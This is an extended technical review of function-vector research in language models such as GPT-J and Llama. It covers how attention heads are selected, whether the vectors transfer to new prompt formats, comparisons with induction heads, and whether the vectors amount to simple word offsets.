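This example uses a head in a middle layer and, for brevity, only three tasks with two shuffled prompts each. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Task | Query and correct answer | Shuffled prompt | With the head's clean average | CIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | big, small | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Antonym | early, late | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
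| Capital | France, Paris | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Capital | Japan, Tokyo | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Past tense | walk, walked | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Past tense | sing, sang | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The head's mean effect is 0.08 on antonyms, 0.04 on capitals and 0.03 on the past tense. Its AIE is the mean of these three numbers, 0.05.

Such a head would rank near the top in GPT-J, where the highest AIE that Todd and colleagues found was about 0.053, meaning that the head raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average. In the row for "big", the patch more than doubles the probability of "small", but only to 0.22, so another word could easily remain the model's top prediction. The ranking doesn't show whether ten such contributions together are enough to change the prediction, which has to be tested by adding the summed vector to new prompts.

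The ranking of heads also depends on measuring effects as differences in probability. A head that raises an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 gets the same score as one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.51, even though the first head doubles the probability. Heads that help on prompts where the model is almost certain to fail can therefore look weak.

### What the ranking selects

Most of the ten GPT-J heads are in the early-middle layers. On ICL prompts they attend mainly to the outputs of the examples, such as "cold" and "short" in a list of opposites. This resembles the behaviour of induction heads, which earlier research had linked to in-context learning. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to "B", which helps the model repeat the sequence. Todd and colleagues tested for this behaviour by running GPT-J on repeated sequences of random tokens. Three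 of the ten heads put between 0.31 and 0.56 of their attention on the token an induction head should attend to. The other seven showed no such pattern, so the ten heads must do more than copy repeated sequences.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models. According to the summary in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026), it showed that many induction heads turn into function vector heads during training, and that function vector heads are the main drivers of in-context learning. An overlap of three heads in a fully trained GPT-J would fit this account.

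A high AIE means that a head's average output helps restore the answer, but the head may still represent the task differently when the prompt's format changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) searches for heads whose outputs stay similar when the same concept appears in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. These heads barely overlap with the heads that have the highest AIE when up to 20 from the top of each ranking are compared, although both kinds sit at similar depths. Patching from one format into the other still found the same function vector heads. The AIE ranking therefore seems reliable for finding the heads that drive the answer, but a researcher looking for the model's most abstract representation of a task would need other heads.

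Averaging over tasks can also hide a head that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a head in layer 11 whose direct contribution works against the correct answer on two rule-based tasks. Disabling the same head on antonyms lowers the correct antonym's score, so the head helps there. Effects of opposite sign partly cancel in the AIE, so such a head can rank in the middle even if it matters a lot to each task.

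### How many heads, and whether to share them

Todd and colleagues chose ten heads after building function vectors from different numbers of heads and measuring zero-shot accuracy on 18 tasks. Accuracy levelled off at around ten heads for most tasks, though it kept improving with more heads for some. The number is therefore tuned to these tasks, but the plateau suggests that the exact choice makes little difference for most of them. They used more heads for models that have more, roughly in proportion. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which applies the method to a model that processes both images and text, reports that performance peaks at 6 to 12 heads and then declines, which it attributes to noise from less informative heads.

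Using one set of heads for all tasks makes the vectors easy to compare, since any difference between two of them must come from what the heads output, not from which heads were summed. It also supports the stronger claim that GPT-J has a general mechanism for passing on tasks rather than a separate one for each. Todd and colleagues broke the effects down by task and found that mostly the same heads stood out each time.

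A shared ranking can miss heads that matter for only a few tasks. A head with an effect of 0.20 on translation and none on the other 17 tasks would have an AIE of only 0.011, about a fifth of the highest value in GPT-J. Pham and colleagues found a similar problem in Llama-3.2-3B when they extracted vectors from prompts that contained an instruction, such as "Find the antonym", instead of examples. When they used a single set of 20 heads chosen by AIE, the vectors could barely reproduce tasks that required capital letters or translation.

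Layer-wise relevance propagation, an alternative to AIE, traces a prediction backwards through the network to estimate how much each head contributed to it. It needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt, whereas AIE needs a separate run for every head. On Llama-3.2-3B, it processed about 1,542 prompts a minute, while AIE processed fewer than five. When the same heads were used for every task, relevance propagation also gave higher accuracy in all three models tested, by up to 19 percentage points. This accuracy advantage disappeared when heads were chosen separately for each task.

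The two methods picked mostly different heads, and in many tasks both sets worked. This weakens any claim that the top ten heads in GPT-J are the only place where the model stores the task. Those ten are enough, but other sets might work as well. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that its implementation of AIE reproduced the published selection on GPT-J. The paper also proposes a way to rank heads without patching, using the size of the difference between each head's average output on task prompts and its average output on ordinary text.

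### Successful prompts and attention heads only

Todd and colleagues average the heads' outputs only over clean prompts that the model answers correctly. If GPT-J had mistaken a list of opposites for a list of related words, its heads would presumably encode the wrong task, and including that run would blur the average. A function vector therefore describes the model when it succeeds and cannot explain why it fails on other prompts. The method also cannot be used to study tasks that the model cannot do at all, such as picking the alphabetically first word in a list, which GPT-J did no better than chance. Todd and colleagues apply a similar filter when they test the vectors, but results on all queries were nearly the same.

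A function vector is built only from the outputs of attention heads because nothing else moves information from the examples to the last token. The perceptrons at that position can then process the information further, but the vector omits their output. It still works much better than the layer average, which includes that output, so the vector can do without it. But some of the perceptrons' work is bound to be in the vector indirectly, because a head in layer 12, for example, reads hidden states that the perceptrons in earlier layers have already changed.

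### Where to insert the vector

Todd and colleagues add the vector about a third of the way up the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. They give no theoretical reason and say only that this works well in practice. The choice makes some sense, because the layers above still have to carry out the task, and a vector added near the top would leave too few layers to do so.

Inserting everything at layer 9 gives the model some head outputs earlier than it would normally compute them. The three heads in the set that behave like induction heads are in layers 8, 12 and 24, so the outputs of the last two arrive three and fifteen layers early. The justification for summing heads across layers is that nearby layers share a common space, but layers 9 and 24 are not near each other.

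To check whether this matters, Todd and colleagues also added each head's average at the head's own layer:

$$h_k' = h_k + \sum_{(\ell,j) \in \mathcal{A},\ \ell = k} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^t$$

The two versions worked about equally well on GPT-J. In zero-shot prompts, separate insertion did worse on translation into French, better on the past tense, and about the same on the other four tasks. In shuffled-label prompts, the two versions did equally well on all six tasks.

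Newer models seem to benefit more from separate insertion. With Gemma-2-2B, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports an average score of 0.570 for separate insertion and 0.442 for the summed vector. Pham and colleagues found that separate insertion did better by up to 16 percentage points in two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B, with both ways of choosing heads. They used instructions instead of examples, so the prompts as well as the models could explain the difference from GPT-J. Separate insertion also doesn't require choosing a layer, but it gives up the single vector that made the original finding striking.

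## Testing whether the vector carries the task to new prompts

Todd and colleagues extracted their function vectors from prompts that all had the same format, ten questions and answers followed by a query. If a vector represents the task itself, adding it should make GPT-J perform the task in prompts that have a different format or contain no useful examples. Todd and colleagues call this portability.

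### Prompts without usable examples

In the basic test, Todd and colleagues use queries that were not part of the extraction. They put each query either in a zero-shot prompt or after ten examples with shuffled answers, and add the task's vector at layer 9 as before. GPT-J is scored as correct if its top prediction is the right answer. They run the test with five random seeds on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

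| Condition | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone, six tasks | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| With the layer average, six tasks | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| With the function vector, six tasks | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| With the function vector, 34 other tasks | 46.1% | 80.4% |

The zero-shot test is much harder than the shuffled-prompt test. Nothing in "Q: big A:" shows that the answer should be an opposite, so all the information about the task has to come from the vector. The answers in a shuffled prompt still give some of that information, for example that the output should be in French.

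The layer average is almost useless in zero-shot prompts, but with shuffled examples it closes about two thirds of the gap between 39.1 and 100 per cent. A high score with shuffled examples is therefore weak evidence that a vector holds the complete task. The shuffled-example test also favours the function vector, because its ten heads were chosen for how well they restore correct answers in shuffled prompts.

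The scores on the 34 other tasks are harder to interpret because the published averages include no baseline for them. In many of these tasks, the model must pick one item from a list of three or five, such as the one fruit among several animals, and a random choice would be right 20 to 33 per cent of the time. However, plots for the individual tasks show that GPT-J picks the right item much more often with the vector than without it.

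The vector had little effect in zero-shot prompts on four tasks: changing a capitalised word to lower case, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym, and judging whether a film review is positive. Hendel and colleagues, using a different method, also got a poor result for lower-case letters on GPT-J, so the cause may be how GPT-J represents that task rather than a fault in either method.

Todd and colleagues tried the vector at every layer. It worked best in the early and middle layers, and its effect dropped sharply about two thirds of the way up the model.

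### What the scores count

These percentages cover only queries that GPT-J answered correctly when given ten proper examples. They measure how much of that ability the vector reproduces on a new prompt, not the model's overall accuracy. If GPT-J could answer 80 per cent of all queries with examples, and the vector helped with none of the others, a score of 57.5 per cent would mean 46 per cent of all queries. Todd and colleagues got only slightly lower accuracy on a few tasks without this filter.

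They also scored only the first token of each answer, so the model gets credit for "Pret" even if it would not have gone on to complete "Pretoria". This probably matters most for French, where many words begin with the same fragment, such as "dé". It cannot affect antonyms, because every word in that dataset is a single token.

The scoring can also miss real effects. The dataset gives "publicité" as the French for "advertisement", but the vector also made GPT-J much more likely to begin "annonce", an equally good translation. For "wolf", the vector raised the probability of "lou", the start of "loup", more than that of any other token, but the model's top prediction was still wrong.

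None of this can explain the rise from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, since the same filter and scoring apply to both figures, but its exact size is less certain.

### Other templates and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues next added the same vectors to prompts in 20 other templates, such as "Input: big Output:" or "x: big f(x):". Average zero-shot accuracy on the six tasks rose from 6.2 to 40.0 per cent, and accuracy with shuffled examples rose from 32.3 to 76.2 per cent. They describe these results as similar to those with the original template, which overstates the similarity, since the zero-shot figure is 17.5 points lower. The results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points in the zero-shot tests, compared with 1.7 for the original template.

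All 20 templates still present inputs and outputs with labels or separators, so a further test used ordinary sentences. For example, GPT-J completes "The word 'limitless', means" with a definition, "without limits", but with the antonym vector added, it writes "finite". Todd and colleagues added the vector at the last token of the sentence and again at every token the model generated. They then checked whether the right answer appeared within the first five generated tokens, or the first ten for capital cities.

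The table compares these results with the same vectors' zero-shot accuracy, which comes from a separate experiment and averages about 52 per cent. There were three sentences for capital cities and five for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Zero-shot with vector | Sentences with vector, lowest to highest | Best sentence without vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 46.0–67.7% | 2.7% |
| Capital letters | 70.5% | 76.1–97.8% | 12.5% |
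| Capital cities | 83.2% | 56.7–72.4% | 23.2% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 19.0–51.2% | 0.3% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 16.1–67.2% | 0.7% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 36.0–82.9% | 0.3% |

The sentences look nothing like the prompts the vectors came from, yet the vectors work to some extent in all of them. The sentence scores are not directly comparable with the zero-shot scores, because the model has up to five tokens to produce the right word in a sentence but must produce it immediately in a zero-shot prompt. This may be why the past-tense task scored so much higher in most sentences than in zero-shot prompts.

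The weakest results for French, past tenses and plurals all came from the same opening, "When I think of x, I usually". GPT-J tends to continue with "think of", which uses two of the five tokens before the answer.

One of the sentences conflicts with the antonym vector because it prompts for a synonym, using the words "can be understood as a synonym for". Given the word "injure", GPT-J normally completes the sentence with "harm", but it writes "heal" when the vector is added. The correct antonym appeared in 52.7 per cent of completions with the vector added, so the vector often overrides the wording of the prompt.

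The French vector sometimes had a broader effect than a one-word translation. GPT-J completed a sentence about the word "link" with "lien" and then carried on in French. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures more than the task in the examples. But they also added the vector at every later token, which may be why GPT-J continued in French.

### Whether the model needs the heads

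Every test so far adds something to the model, so together they show that the vector is often sufficient to make GPT-J perform a task, but not that these ten heads are necessary when it normally learns a task from examples. Testing that requires disabling the heads while leaving the examples intact.

Yin and Steinhardt ran this test on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether in-context learning depends more on the heads that supply function vectors, which they call FV heads, or on induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism. GPT-J was not one of the models, and the closest to it was Pythia 6.9B, which is about the same size and was also trained on the Pile.

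To measure how strongly a head behaves like an induction head, Yin and Steinhardt used a sequence of 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, followed by an exact copy, $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$. When the model reads $r'_i$, an induction head should attend to $r_{i+1}$, the token that came next the first time. The induction score of a head $a$ is the sum of the attention it gives to those tokens:

$$S_I(a, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

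They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and divided by the total attention, so every score lies between 0 and 1. The tokens are random, so knowledge of language cannot help a head score well. They scored FV heads by causal indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues had.

They then took the top 2 per cent of heads on each measure, which in GPT-J would be about nine heads, close to the ten used for its function vectors. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. Still, the FV heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and the induction heads had similarly high FV scores. If removing induction heads damages in-context learning, this might therefore be because some of them also act as FV heads.

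To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads but left any that were among the top 2 per cent of FV heads, and vice versa. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average output over the task prompts. They chose FV heads using 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, which is stricter than testing heads on the tasks used to select them. Each prompt contained ten examples.

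Disabling FV heads lowered accuracy substantially, even when the induction heads stayed in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the FV heads lowered accuracy little more than disabling random heads. In the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally, and the difference grew with model size. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another head gave similar results.

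This is good evidence that larger models rely on FV heads when they learn from examples. It does not show that they rely on these heads alone, because some accuracy remained. Backup heads may also have made up for part of the loss, in which case the experiment underestimates how much the intact model uses FV heads.

Disabling FV heads hurt Pythia 2.8B's performance, as it did the other models', but adding function vectors to shuffled prompts failed to restore most of its accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the reason may be its narrow attention heads, which are only 80 dimensions wide. They also found unusually high scores for the best FV heads in Pythia 1B, whose heads are 256 dimensions wide, the same as GPT-J's. If head width does matter, GPT-J may be especially well suited to extracting function vectors, but the comparison covers too few models to separate the effect of width from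 that of other differences.

Their results seem to contradict earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, which had linked induction heads closely to in-context learning. They disagree partly because the two groups measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. A model can improve on that measure by detecting repeated names or phrases, without learning any task. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure on texts from the Pile, disabling induction heads hurt performance more than disabling FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

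### The order in which the heads appear

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight saved versions of each Pythia model from different points in its training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and FV heads after about 16,000. With only eight versions per model, these step counts are approximate, but induction heads appeared first in all seven models.

Many heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed from an FV head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that a model learns first and then partly replaces with a better one. This does not explain the FV heads that had low induction scores throughout training.

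They also consider whether FV heads might combine induction with some other mechanism, which would lower their induction scores by dividing their attention between the two. But if induction were essential to these heads, the ones with low induction scores should matter less, and disabling those alone did serious damage.

Accuracy with examples began to rise around when induction heads appeared, well before the FV heads appeared, and kept rising gradually. A partly trained model can therefore learn something from examples without strong FV heads. Nobody has reported the same analysis for GPT-J.

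### The same task given as an instruction

A user can prompt a model to name capitals by giving examples or by writing the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". If the model has a single representation of the task, both prompts should produce it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from instructions and comparing them with vectors from examples.

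They had Llama-3.1-405B write instructions for 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks and kept the five instructions that worked best for each task. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with one of three kinds of uninformative text: a random-looking sequence of tokens about as probable as the instruction, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They then ranked the attention heads much as before and summed the average outputs of the top 20.

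In the best models, the vectors from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. They were much less effective in base models, which are trained only to predict text, than in versions trained further to follow instructions. GPT-J is a base model, so the method might work poorly on it.

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared only seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt mostly use different heads. The overlap is still far larger than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average in either model. Vectors from examples also did worse in zero-shot prompts than in prompts with shuffled examples, and the reverse was true of vectors from instructions.

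Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, possibly because they contain different information about the task. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from adding a larger vector.

Davidson and colleagues also argue that examples are the more basic way for a model to learn a task, partly because heads selected with instructions were more useful for building vectors from examples than heads selected with examples were for building vectors from instructions. Their measurements of individual heads give less support to this, because the heads selected with examples transferred better by this measure. In prompts with instructions, they had 28 to 50 per cent of the average effect of heads selected with instructions. In prompts with examples, heads selected with instructions had only 16 to 25 per cent of the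 average effect of heads selected with examples.

They acknowledge that failing to find a common representation with function vectors does not prove that none exists. The model might combine what it learns from examples and instructions in a later component that this method does not examine.

### The same task as multiple choice

Another way to change the format is to keep the examples but present them differently. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports an experiment with seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals. Each relation appeared as open questions in English, as open questions in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions in English. The experiment used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

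For the same relation, the function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. The format of the question therefore affected the vectors more than the relation did.

To test whether differences in direction change what the model does, the researchers gave the models prompts with three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two examples of translation into French. Without intervention, a model tends to continue with French. They then added an antonym vector and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. In the case shown in the table, Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty". Without the vector, it gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent.

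| Source of the antonym vector | Tokens that gained most from the function vector | Change in "sweet" with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31 points; "dou", +27 points | +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket, +53 points | +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards "su" and "dou", which begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", both meaning "sweet". It had captured both the antonym relation and the language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. Across relations, function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so they seem to carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language.

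The concept vectors in the last column come from the heads whose outputs stay similar across formats. These vectors favoured "sweet" whatever their source. They can strengthen a task already present in the prompt, but they had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts, where a function vector can start the task without examples.

### A reply open to Todd and colleagues

Todd and colleagues could answer that these experiments test something different from theirs. They took a vector from one format and added it to prompts in others. A vector can work in many formats even if the model would produce a different vector from each. Their results with ordinary sentences are strong evidence that vectors are portable in this more limited sense, and no later experiment on GPT-J contradicts them.

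They could also point out that nearly orthogonal vectors may still have the task in common. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part $F$ with length 3 and a task part $T$ with length 1, and that all the parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarities are then

$$\cos(F_1 + T_1,\; F_1 + T_2) = \frac{9}{10}, \qquad \cos(F_1 + T_1,\; F_2 + T_1) = \frac{1}{10}$$

With these invented lengths, two different tasks in the same format have a similarity of 0.9, while the same task in two formats has a similarity of only 0.1, even though its task part is identical in both. This is close to the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. The example shows that low similarity alone cannot rule out a shared task part, though it does not prove that the model's vectors have this structure. *Causality ≠ Invariance* accepts that function vectors carry abstract information about the task and can have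 causal effects across formats.

This reply works less well for a stronger claim in the original paper. Because the vectors work in ordinary sentences, Todd and colleagues suggest that the representation a model forms from examples is similar to one it uses when predicting natural text. Adding a vector shows only that the model can respond to it in those sentences. To show that the model forms a similar vector on its own, they would have to extract one from sentences that call for an antonym without listing examples, and compare the two. The results for instructions and multiple-choice questions suggest that the two vectors would differ, perhaps considerably.

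## Testing what the vector contains and what it cannot express

Todd and colleagues give three arguments against two explanations of how a function vector could help GPT-J answer "Paris" to "France" without representing the task of naming capitals. The vector could make all capitals more likely, and the model's own association between France and Paris would then make Paris the most likely answer. The vector could also be an offset that leads from any country to its capital, like those Mikolov and colleagues found between word vectors. Either would be less surprising than a representation of the task.

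At the model's output the two explanations amount to the same thing. Let $h$ be the final hidden state and $u_w$ the decoder's stored vector for the word $w$. If we ignore the decoder's rescaling, adding a vector $v$ changes the word's score to

$$u_w \cdot (h + v) = u_w \cdot h + u_w \cdot v$$

The last term adds a fixed bonus to each word's score that doesn't depend on the query. Suppose that a prompt about China gives "China" 10 points, "Beijing" 7 and "Paris" 4, and that $v$ adds 5 points to every capital and none to any country. "Beijing" then has the highest score, 12. In a prompt about France, where "Paris" already scores higher than "Beijing", the same bonus produces "Paris". A fixed offset can therefore give the right answer for many countries, as long as each country's capital already scores higher than the other capitals.

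### Word offsets inside a transformer

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that transformers seem to use offsets of this kind. They studied GPT-2 in four sizes, as well as GPT-J and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Their three main tasks were naming capital cities, capitalising colour words and putting verbs into the past tense.

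When GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, has to name the capital of Poland, applying the logit lens after every layer shows that the middle layers decode to "Poland". At layer 19 the prediction switches abruptly to "Warsaw" and stays there. The switch usually happens when a multilayer perceptron adds its output to the hidden state, and it comes at a similar relative depth in all the models, about two thirds of the way up.

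Merullo and colleagues then saved the perceptron output that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and tested it on prompts unrelated to capitals. One prompt repeats "table mug free China" and stops where "China" should come next. They replaced the perceptron outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth place among the model's predictions to about third, and it became the top prediction for 21.3 per cent of countries. The equivalent vectors for capital letters and the past tense made the correct word the top prediction in 53.5 and 7.8 per cent of cases, respectively.

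These rates are modest, but each vector came from a single prompt. The results also fit a fixed bonus, since the right capital was already near the top before the intervention. Subtracting the vector for upper-case letters made the model produce lower-case words, as expected of an offset.

On GPT-J, the same procedure worked very well for capital letters but only weakly for capital cities and the past tense. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may solve those two tasks in a less general way, or that the layers they had chosen for GPT-2 Medium were wrong for GPT-J. Among six further tasks, they found the mechanism only in those where inputs and outputs correspond one-to-one.

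They also found that the word offset matters only when the model must recall something that is not in the prompt. After they removed 24 multilayer perceptrons from BLOOM, its accuracy fell to 1 per cent when it had to capitalise a colour, but dropped by only 17 per cent when it could copy the colour as written. Function vectors also work on tasks where the answer is in the prompt, such as picking the one fruit from a list of animals, and word offsets are unlikely to explain those results.

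The rival explanation remains credible for capitals, and later work on Llama-2-7b has strengthened it. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) computed sums such as Athens − Greece + China from the model's hidden states and checked whether "Beijing" was the closest of the words in the task. They got 47 per cent of such analogies right with the raw states, and 80 per cent after multiplying each state by a matrix built from the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings. They attribute the difference to the large amount of other information in raw hidden states, such as spelling, which hides the offsets. They did not expect the method to work for opposites, for the same reason Todd and colleagues give in their first argument.

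### Opposites and other cycles

If adding an offset $v$ turned "big" into "small" and "small" back into "big", then $2v = 0$, so $v$ would be zero and could not change either word. Since one fixed vector does make GPT-J produce opposites, Todd and colleagues conclude that it does something other than shift one word to another.

This reasoning assumes that the sum lands exactly on the other word, whereas a model only has to score that word above all others. The argument survives this objection. Write $s(a \mid b)$ for the score of word $a$ when the query is $b$, and $\beta(a)$ for the fixed bonus that the vector gives to $a$. To get both directions right, each opposite must at least beat a repetition of the query:

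$$s(\text{small} \mid \text{big}) + \beta(\text{small}) > s(\text{big} \mid \text{big}) + \beta(\text{big})$$

$$s(\text{big} \mid \text{small}) + \beta(\text{big}) > s(\text{small} \mid \text{small}) + \beta(\text{small})$$

When we add the two lines, the bonuses cancel:

$$s(\text{small} \mid \text{big}) + s(\text{big} \mid \text{small}) > s(\text{big} \mid \text{big}) + s(\text{small} \mid \text{small})$$

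Whatever the bonuses, this holds only if the model already preferred the opposite to a repetition for at least one of the two words. A vector that only promotes certain words therefore cannot make the model give the opposite of each word in a pair if it would otherwise repeat both.

The evidence that GPT-J maps antonym pairs in both directions is weak. An offset that worked in only one direction for every pair would still be 50 per cent accurate on a list that contained each pair both ways round. The antonym vector's zero-shot accuracy is 48.2 per cent, and Todd and colleagues do not report how often it succeeds in both directions on the same pair. However, with the vector added, GPT-J does turn some positive words into negative ones, such as "improvement" into "deterioration" and "credible" into "unbelievable", and also turns the negative word "erroneous" into "correct".

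Sequences that wrap around provide a further test. Taking the next day seven times leads from Monday back to Monday, so an offset $v$ for this task would have to satisfy $7v = 0$. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from prompts that mixed days, months, letters and numbers. The table lists their published examples that wrap around, with one ordinary step for comparison.

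| Query | GPT-J alone | With "next item" vector | With "previous item" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |
| December | December | January | November |
| January | January | February | December |
| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |

These are selected examples, but both vectors also raised GPT-J's accuracy well above its zero-shot level on the full datasets.

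The argument applies only to tasks that contain cycles. Naming capitals and forming the past tense do not, so a function vector could still work as a word offset for those tasks. The argument also does not rule out every linear operation, since an affine map can swap opposites.

### Decoding and rebuilding the vector

Todd and colleagues next applied the logit lens to the function vectors. If a vector works by promoting likely answers, decoding it directly with $D$ should produce those answers. It does for many tasks. The capitals vector decodes to cities, the plurals vector to plural nouns, and the vector for judging film reviews to "positive" and "negative". However, the antonym vector decodes to words about reversal or opposition, such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the French vector decodes mostly to meaningless fragments.

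To find out whether the decoded words explain the effect, they built new vectors that decode to the same words. They took the distribution $Q_t = D(v_t)$ over the whole vocabulary, restricted it to its $k$ most probable tokens to get $Q_{tk}$, and searched for the vector whose own decoding came closest to it:

$$\hat{v}_{tk} = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}(Q_{tk}, D(v))$$

Cross-entropy (CE) measures how poorly one distribution predicts another. The vectors were rebuilt using the top 100 tokens and, separately, all 50,000 or so, then tested on zero-shot prompts.

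| Task | First tokens of the decoded vector | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capital letters | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | Fragments and symbols | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
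| Past tense | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The vectors rebuilt from 100 tokens match the target probabilities almost perfectly but are nearly useless on four of the six tasks. The most prominent words in a function vector therefore do not explain why it works on those tasks. The capital-cities task is the exception, at 58.1 per cent, and is also the task for which a word offset is most plausible.

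The gap between the last column and the original is weaker evidence that the vector contains more than a list of words to promote, although Todd and colleagues count it as evidence too. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and a hidden state has only 4,096 numbers, so a vector that matched every token's probability exactly would almost certainly point in the same direction as the original. The gap probably has two other causes. The decoder rescales its input, so matching the probabilities does not fix the rebuilt vector's length, which affects how strongly the vector acts when added at layer 9. The match is also slightly imperfect, and cross-entropy gives little weight to errors on improbable tokens. This might also explain why matching all the tokens gave a worse result for capital cities than matching 100, although both figures varied by more than 15 points between runs.

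A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence against a fixed bonus. Todd and colleagues added a function vector and measured how much the log probability of each token rose. If the vector only gave each word a fixed bonus, the same words would gain most for every query. With the capitals vector and the query "South Africa", the largest gains were for "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", at 4.7, and for the beginnings of other South African places such as Johannesburg and Durban. With "Syria", the largest gains were for "Damascus", at 4.9, and other Syrian places. "London" and "Moscow", among the first words in the decoded vector, gained only 1.3 and 1.1 for South Africa. A gain of 4.7 multiplies a probability by about 110, and a gain of 1.3 multiplies it by less than 4.

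The antonym vector behaved the same way. For "static" it promoted "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic", but it barely changed the output for "counterpart" and "destroy". These are only a few queries, but they show that a vector's effect depends on the query, even for capitals.

### Adding the vector at later layers

The third argument depends on where the vector is added to the model. Its effect drops sharply in GPT-J's upper layers, and even more sharply after about layer 48 of the 80 in Llama 2 70B. A vector that acted directly on the output would not show this drop, because layers only add to the hidden state, so it would reach the decoder intact from any layer, including the last. Todd and colleagues conclude that the middle layers must process the vector nonlinearly before it can change the answer. The offsets that Merullo and colleagues found, by contrast, work best in late layers.

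Another possible explanation for the drop is the vector's length. Hidden states in transformers tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so a vector with the right length for layer 9 may be too short to have much effect at layer 24. Todd and colleagues could have checked this by lengthening the vector in proportion, but they report no such test. The drop also does not occur on every task, since GPT-J's accuracy with the vector stayed fairly flat across the layers on tasks where it has to pick an item from the prompt.

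Even where the drop is clear, the last step could be an offset. Function vectors stop working about two thirds of the way through the layers, which is also where Merullo and colleagues saw the prediction switch from the country to its capital. The vector might set the task in the middle layers, and a perceptron might then add the offset that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". For opposites, the offset would have to vary with the word. Researchers could test this by adding a function vector at layer 9 and comparing the later perceptrons' outputs with the saved offsets, but neither group did.

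### Adding and subtracting whole tasks

Function vectors may not be word offsets, but they might follow similar arithmetic among themselves. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item (Italy), name the first item's capital (Rome), copy the last item (France) or name the last item's capital (Paris). They extracted vectors for the first three tasks and combined them to obtain the fourth:

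$$v^*_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

This should work if each vector is the sum of one part for the position and another for the operation. Subtracting "first-copy" would then remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital".

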